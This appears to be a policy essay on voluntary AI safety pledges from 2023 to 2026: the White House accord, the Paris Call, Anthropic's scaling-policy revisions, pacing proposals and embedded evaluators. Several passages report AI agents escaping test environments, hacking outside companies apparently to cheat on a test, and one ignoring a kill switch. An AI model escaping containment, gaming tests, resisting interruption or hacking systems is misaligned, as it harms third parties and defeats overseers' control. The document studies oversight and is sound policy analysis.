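The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. These two gaps largely overlap, because the July group consisted of the Forum's six members plus Inflection, which scored 37%. The researchers suspect that the July group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, those companies might have done much of what the scores measure even if they hadn't signed.

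Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, Amazon and Google each met one, and the other eleven companies published nothing that earned a point. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, which does not match its own counts.) The next-lowest average was 34%, for rewards for reporting flaws. This is more surprising, because a company that wants people to claim a reward has good reason to advertise it.

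Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content partly because half of them made no sound or image models and had nothing to mark. All 16 got a point for joining a forum where companies share information because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute, but the researchers could not establish that anyone shared information about risks there. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, which had agreed to give the institute access to their models, got the point for sharing information with the government.

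### What a compliance score measures

These scores measure what companies disclose, so they can understate or overstate how well a company behaves. A company that guards its weights well may score zero because it keeps its methods secret to avoid helping thieves. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company was doing something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse material.

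Wang and colleagues describe an earlier check, from July 2024, in which Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on information sharing and public reporting, which broadly matches the later scores. But both studies rely on companies' accounts of themselves, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

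A good score did not guarantee good conduct at OpenAI, which scored best for disclosure but later had some of the most serious known failures to contain its models. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The scoring stopped at the end of 2024, so it could not have captured this, but one of the five points OpenAI missed was for empowering its trust and safety teams.

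Wang and colleagues propose that, six months after signing a pledge, companies publish a report on what they did about each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. These reports would make the scores more complete, but only someone with access to the company could check whether they were true.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories included the main American developers, Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below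 that level.

None of the White House commitments went as far as that last promise. But each company sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. Outsiders can easily check whether a framework exists and, with some effort, judge whether it is any good, but they can rarely tell whether the company follows it.

By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these twelve between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. A company that adopted all the best practices already found across the frameworks could have scored 52%, so the strictness of the criteria does not fully explain the low scores. Most of the frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and named no level of capability at which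 the company would pause development. The companies had met the deadline for publishing a framework but left out much of what would have made the Seoul promise testable.

Governments did little to press companies on their pledges. The Paris summit's joint statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, praised the earlier summits but only "noted" the voluntary commitments that companies had made there.

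### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The next major pledge came in September 2026. In July, a group of OpenAI's software agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In September, Amodei asked American developers to slow down. President Donald Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax", invited nearly two dozen technology executives to lunch at the White House on 29 September, and six of them signed a one-page document with him.

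The accord is about current frontier models. Its title uses "superintelligence" as Trump does, to mean AI in general, rather than in the researchers' sense. On the day of the accord, he ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI, wherever the law allows. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the order also gave officials 60 days to propose a definition.

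Amodei signed for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed an earlier pledge in 2023.

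The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company is to have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking other systems.
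2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

The accord doesn't name an auditor or a common method of testing, so each company can choose both. It doesn't define "independent" or "robust" either. The auditor only has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls that work as designed could pass. The reports go to the board, and the accord has no counterpart to the sixth commitment of 2023, which obliged companies to report to the public.

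The accord also sets no level of danger at which a company must halt training or withhold a model, though it does require companies to fix the problems they find. OpenAI had halted training of its most advanced models days earlier, after one of them escaped its testing environment and reached the open internet. According to Israel National News, the company said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. The accord would not have required OpenAI to stop, and it would not prevent the company from restarting too early.

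Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, points out that the accord has no legal weight and only suggests that companies "should" put the four layers in place. The signatories use firmer language in the closing lines, where they describe their companies as committed to doing so whether or not a law requires it. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The comparison with a constitution is poor, because courts can enforce a constitution. "Morally binding" is more accurate, because a signatory that breaks the promise risks only its reputation.

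Breaking the pledge may bring blame on the six well-known people who signed in their own names, but only if somebody notices. Fear of blame helped to sustain the nuclear test moratorium because nobody could hide a test in the atmosphere. An outsider can probably find out whether Meta has hired an auditor and set up a board committee. But if the auditor finds that the controls have failed and the board does nothing, the public may never hear of it. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* calls it an open question how, and how soon, companies would correct any conflict with the pledge.

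The accord's effect depends on the company. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* judges that it goes little further than what frontier developers had already promised, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently agreed to host embedded evaluators. It may be a bigger change for signatories that had made no such promise. It fits Nvidia poorly, because Nvidia influences frontier AI mainly by selling chips, which the accord does not cover. Wang and colleagues had found the same fault in the 2023 commitments, which put identical duties on companies in very different businesses.

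The accord changed the American government's position on outside evaluation. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI who attended the lunch, had dismissed such assessments as "pseudoscience". Other officials distrusted the evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. After 29 September a company could no longer cite the president's opposition as a reason to keep evaluators out. The regular meetings may also matter if they make it legally safer for rivals to discuss safety with each other.

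Afterwards Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies' "accepting responsibility", according to Basu. The accord lacks auditor standards and stopping rules. Someone still has to supply them if Amodei is right, but government officials have little reason to do so if the White House takes Sacks's view.

### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

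Six weeks later, on 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 people from governments, companies and research. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The call, described in detail in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), goes further than the White House accord in several places.

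| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | United States | Six, including France and Canada |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | Ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral |
| Outside testing | An auditor checks the company's controls | Qualified independent experts assess models "where appropriate" |
| Publication | No duty to publish | Non-sensitive test results go into a public repository |
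| Serious incidents | Each company fixes its own problems | Signatories strengthen early warnings and notification |
| Stopping a model | No provision | Developers build a way to interrupt it, with no rule on when to use it |
| Deadlines and penalties | None | None |

The public repository is the most useful of these promises for outsiders. If companies reported results in a standard form, researchers could compare them and easily notice when one was missing. But companies may leave out anything sensitive, and they can most plausibly say that about the details of the tests that matter most, those on biological weapons and loss of control.

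The phrase "where appropriate" similarly weakens outside testing. A company that refuses an evaluator can argue that testing was not appropriate in that case, and since the Call sets no common risk limits, nobody can show that the company has exceeded one. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks effective means of enforcement.

A company could keep its promise to build a way of interrupting its models and still find that the mechanism does not work when needed. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI had to pause testing in late September after an agent failed to respond to a "kill switch". An independent test would be much better evidence that such a mechanism works.

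Governments also promised to open secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. The whistleblower channels could do more for verification than anything the companies signed, because hidden breaches are more likely to be detected if employees can safely speak to a government. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French government's communiqué contains no timetable, so the channels may be slow to open.

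The Call's biggest gaps are in its list of signatories. China, Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States, though it sent its treasury secretary to the meeting. Macron and the leaders of eight other countries took part, so at least three of those nine governments also did not sign. The Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

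The Call remains open to new signatories, but there is little reason to join. Signing gives a company no access to chips, customers or information that it could not get otherwise, and there is no penalty for staying out. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to raise the subject at the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the UN Secretary-General called later in November for a global framework. Either effort might bring in more governments, but neither yet gives the current signatories any leverage over Google, Meta or China.

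### When the state can compel

Governments can back voluntary promises with more than disapproval. In June 2026, the American government created a voluntary scheme for early access to powerful models, and ten days later it forced a company to withdraw two such models.

An earlier draft of the executive order would have asked companies for 90 days of access before release. Several companies planned to send executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May, but Trump cancelled it. He told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026). On 2 June he signed a version that cut the period to 30 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the change followed industry complaints of overregulation.

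*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets out a three-step process. First, agencies develop a classified test of how well models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Finally, developers of such models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of power grids or banks. The company and the government choose these partners together.

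The scheme is narrow because its threshold depends only on cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is covered only if it is also good at hacking. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer three. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs a caucus on AI, criticised the order for still leaving companies free to release powerful models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

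On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic took them offline but said the government's concern about a possible security problem did not justify withdrawing them. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

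The June order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, but this disclaimer covers only that section. Another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including export control. Early access is therefore voluntary under the order, but a company that declines it still has to deal with a department that can take its product off the market.

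A company that releases a model without offering early access gains a few weeks on its rivals. But it may decide that this gain is not worth even a modest risk that the government will then force it to withdraw the model for 19 days, as happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's restraint with GPT-5.6 fits this account, although the company may have had its own reasons to start with a small release.

A threat of this kind enforces a promise well only if companies know what triggers it. The threshold is classified, and the government has kept the framework confidential. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). By early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, The Information reported. The government can check what a participating company gives it, but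 neither the public nor rival companies can tell which companies take part. A company that hands over its model for the full 30 days therefore has no assurance that its competitors do the same.

It is also unclear what the government was enforcing. It was already feuding with Anthropic, which had refused to remove protections from its technology, and The National (2026) contrasts the government's treatment of the company with its general commitment to deregulation. No published evidence shows that Anthropic had broken a promise about safety or early access. If companies conclude that they are as likely to lose a model over a political quarrel as over a safety failure, they will respond to the threat by staying on good terms with the White House rather than by testing carefully.

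The dispute also increased European distrust of American dominance in AI just before leaders of the G7 countries met Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in France that month. Governments whose citizens use American models had no part in the voluntary scheme or the decision to withdraw those models.

### Whether pledges prepare law or delay it

Supporters often defend voluntary pledges as a first draft of the law. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* expressed hope that the commitments would be a step toward binding rules. President Joe Biden's administration was already preparing an executive order that placed some mandatory requirements on developers, and he signed it that October. The signatories of the 2026 accord also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or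 regulations".

The best evidence for this view comes from outside Washington. In 2025, California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks much like those companies had promised in Seoul. In the European Union, the binding AI Act came first, followed by a voluntary Code of Practice that fills in details the act left open. Developers can sign the code and follow it to show that they comply with the act, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. OpenAI has signed the code, but companies that don't sign still have to obey the act.

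Critics reply that a pledge lets a government look active without passing any laws. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the June order as a way to put off decisions about new rules. Trump presented the September accord as a reason not to regulate, praising the companies for "tremendous self-policing". At the time, more than seven in ten voters told pollsters they preferred candidates who backed stricter controls on AI. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

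Delaying a law does harm even if it eventually passes. After the summer's escapes, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that companies' voluntary reports had proven insufficient. Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, with power to investigate, before the next major incident.

The federal record since 2023 supports the critics. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the voluntary commitments outlasted the binding rules they were supposed to lead to, and the 2026 accord still left federal law for later. The pledges may not have caused the delay, since Congress might have done no more without them. Pledges seem to help where a legislature already wants to act and needs to know what companies can accept, as in California, but a government that prefers not to regulate can cite them to justify that choice.

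To turn the accord into a statute, legislators would also have to decide who may serve as an auditor, what the auditor may see, who reads the report, and what a company must do with a model that fails.

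## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

The Seoul commitments made no exception based on what a company's rivals do, but the safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all contain one. Some of these clauses let a company relax its safeguards if a rival is careless, and others require it to do more if its rivals are careful.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made the most generous promise of this sort in its 2018 Charter. It pledged to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

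A laggard that kept to the Charter would stop competing, unlike the laggard in the Leuven model's Subversion case, so the frontrunner could take its time. But this works only if the frontrunner believes the promise, and OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is to AGI. Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* that Amodei claims Anthropic had a lead of several months in early 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic went on competing. OpenAI could answer that Anthropic was not close enough to AGI, or not value-aligned, and no outsider could prove it wrong.

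In its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. OpenAI has since published a separate document for regulators, in which it still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

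The public admission is the most useful of these conditions, because outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had loosened something. The test of overall risk offers less protection than it seems to if several companies apply it. Suppose a careless release has raised the chance of a catastrophe to 10%, and four other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding half a percentage point. Each could call its own contribution small, but together they add two percentage points. A company that only has to be more careful than the least careful developer may also end up far below its original standard.

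The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has looser wording. The company argues that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless other developers apply them too. It recommends these safeguards to the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt something similar. It doesn't promise to announce a change or to stay more protective than its rivals.

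The argument that one company's safeguards achieve little unless its rivals match them is sound for misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will use the least protected model that is good enough, so extra protection on other models achieves little. The argument is much less convincing for loss of control. If two companies each run a system with a 5% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 10%. Either company can nearly halve that chance by fixing its own system, whatever the other does.

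### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other developer had a comparable one. The policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model became capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

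The commitment was never quite unconditional. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a study published by the research organisation GovAI, trace an exception for rivals back to the first version:

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | How rivals' conduct changes this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic pauses | It may loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a catastrophe |
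| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic pauses | It may lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | It delays if it is clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards |

The policy had an effect while the promise to pause was in force. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third safety level, meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting chemical or biological weapons. The company says that having to comply pushed it to build better filters for dangerous requests. That month it also narrowed the level's security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

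Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In the accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold. Models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards could not be achieved by any single company, and the research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

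In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet.

Anthropic therefore now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Alone, it will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish a risk report every three to six months, and log and monitor its critical AI development work. It recommends that every frontier developer go further and make a strong argument that its models will not contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic promises to act on its rivals' position in only three situations, all of which turn on evidence about those rivals:

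- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It then delays as needed until it can make the strong argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make the argument. It then delays as needed until its safeguards match theirs.
- It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost. It then makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay.

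A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

The list leaves out the situation Anthropic says it fears, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. It remains free to pause, and in November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). If it goes ahead largely because rivals' models make its own contribution to the danger relatively small, the risk report must compare its safeguards with those of its competitors and be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees.

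### The critics and the reply

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the old policy. He still thinks that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for developers and governments to trust each other later. In a second post, Mowshowitz calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time.

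Williams and Freund were at first critical of Anthropic's weaker promise but became more favourable. Anthropic could have kept the original promise and either fallen behind or used the exception for rivals, which would have tempted it to understate how much danger its own models added. They prefer a company that admits what it will not do, and they note that Anthropic lowered none of the safeguards already in place. But they concede that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a risk report will not get the same attention if the company admits to high risk and goes ahead anyway. Other companies may also copy the weaker promise without copying the reports.

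The timing partly supports the critics, because Anthropic changed its rule just as the rule was about to matter. On 10 February 2026, the company reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the next threshold for automated research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk that a model might pursue goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it did not simply avoid the subject.

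The argument resumed in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI included the revision in a list of complaints about Anthropic. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He also listed costly decisions from the past year. For example, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February, the same month it dropped its promise to pause, but gave them only to a small group of partners until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back a model without a rule that requires it. But Anthropic believed it was months ahead at the time, which makes caution easier, so the decision is only weak evidence of what it would do with a careless rival close behind.

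### Three developers, one of which never joins

A conditional promise protects a company from being overtaken, but it may never require the company to do anything. *Same Song, New Ticker* (techtrenches.dev) describes an earlier Anthropic pledge that applied only if every rival slowed down too. It calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would never slow down.

Suppose developers A, B and C have 40%, 35% and 25% of the world's frontier compute, and C will never slow down. If all three race, the chance of a disaster is 20%. That chance falls in proportion to the share of compute held by companies that slow down. A future without disaster is worth 100 to each company. A company that slows down loses 10 if only C gains on it, and 25 if both rivals do.

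| Who slows down | Chance of disaster | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 80 | 80 |
| Only A | 12% | 63 | 88 |
| Only B | 13% | 87 | 62 |
| A and B | 5% | 85 | 85 |

Of three developers, A and B each do better if they slow down together than if all three race. But if A promises to slow down whatever the others do, B gets a payoff of 88 by racing and only 85 by slowing down too, so B races and A gets 63. If A and B each promise to slow down only if *both* other developers do, then C, the smallest developer, can block the slowdown by refusing, and A and B get 80 each.

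Now suppose A and B each promise to slow down once developers with at least 60% of frontier compute have made the same promise. Together they have 75%, so the promise binds them both, and each gets 85. Neither gains by backing out, because the other would then be free to race and both would fall back to 80. Signing first is also safe, because A doesn't have to slow down until B signs.

In this example, any threshold above 40% and up to 75% works, and "most of the frontier compute" falls inside that range. A threshold of 80% would give C its veto back. At 40%, A would reach the threshold alone, so B could stay out and profit from A's restraint.

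A threshold does not help if the outsider is dangerous enough by itself. With C racing, A and B gain from slowing down only if the remaining chance of disaster is below 10%, half of what it was. Anthropic argued that the least careful developers would set the pace, which amounts to claiming that most of the danger would remain. The arrangement also fails if C's progress raises the loss from slowing down to more than 15, from 10. With a threshold of 60%, though, the promise lapses once C's share of compute exceeds 40%, which frees A and B to speed up again.

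### Waiting for others, and knowing when they have moved

Unlike the promises in this example, which depend on what other companies have signed, Anthropic's clause on strong safeguards depends on what they have done. If two developers adopted that clause and each waited for the other to improve its safeguards first, both could race indefinitely without violating it.

A policy's starting point therefore matters. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could loosen if rivals were careless, and now starts from weaker ones, which it can tighten if rivals are careful. Among careful companies, the old arrangement keeps everyone restrained until one company lowers its safeguards, while the new one leaves them all waiting for another to adopt stricter safeguards first. With a developer like C in the race, either arrangement can end without restraint.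 But in the 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic said that if it lowered its safeguards, it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

When companies are waiting for their rivals to act on safety, one can go first in the hope that the others will follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's. But a pause that loses months of revenue would cost a rival much more to copy than a framework does.

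A company also has to recognise when its condition has been met. Suppose four rivals all have excellent safeguards, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each one, independently of the rest. It would then have only a 41% chance of obtaining such evidence about all four, so in most cases that clause would not require it to delay, even though every rival had excellent safeguards.

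Even a company's own position can be hard to judge. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, drew on extensive private data from Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but concluded only that it was plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, when the threshold was 2. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it *expected* from future models. The clauses about competitors may therefore soon apply for the first time, but the public cannot see the forecasts behind the announcement, and Anthropic has far less access to its rivals than METR had to Anthropic.

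Shares of compute are easier to estimate than the quality of a safety argument. In the example, A and B together hold 75% of compute. An observer who estimated their share at anywhere from 60% to 90% would still correctly conclude that they had reached the 60% threshold.

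## The company pledges of 2026 to slow frontier development

In a June 2026 document on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic said that slowing down would help only if developers could check that others were slowing down too. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed a training run without any such check on its rivals, OpenAI had halted some of its training twice, and leaders of the four largest American developers had endorsed a slower pace.

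Anthropic's June document also showed how much AI development already depended on AI. According to a summary from Fudan University, the company's Claude models wrote over 80% of the code merged into its repositories as of May, up from less than 10% before early 2025. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024.

### From the July letter to the September essay

In July, more than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. The letter, quoted in part in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that Dean Ball, a policy writer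 who signed the letter, said most signatories he knew had in mind temporarily slowing development to a pace still much faster than today's.

The Hugging Face incident made the subject more urgent. Hugging Face detected an intrusion in mid-July, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The models had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Mowshowitz adds that for months OpenAI had been training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that it discovered this access only after the attack.

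Other developers had similar incidents, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists by date. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic said that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a break-in by one of its models on 5 August. On 18 September, Google admitted that Gemini had got into three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. The public learned of those break-ins four months late, so it is unlikely to notice quickly if a company breaks a promise about its training schedule.

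Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

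1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can verify compliance.

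Amodei said slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

The endorsements came within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m., although Hassabis added that the details needed working through. Altman also promised that OpenAI would have embedded evaluators. Apart from that, none of the three set a date or said how much anyone would slow down.

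Trump rejected the idea. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists him and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among those who disagreed with a slowdown, and the accord both men signed on 29 September set no limit on the pace of development. The second step therefore lacked the government support Amodei had asked for. Altman had said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Without government support, the next moves depended on each company acting alone.

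### What embedded evaluators may see and say

Amodei called embedding evaluators in companies the key step for making pacing verifiable. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the company's training process and its finished models. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

Anthropic compares this to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect, as Clubic notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. One difference, as Sinha pointed out, is that the company invites its own evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm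 Suzu Labs adds that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He expects Anthropic's six evaluators to spend most of their time just keeping up with what the company produces.

The six come from METR and got this level of access in October. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic worries that the architecture details could leak, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees.

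METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to redact information only in narrow categories they agreed on in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes these terms. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had recently become more open.

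Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators with a middle level of access see more than SecureBio and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

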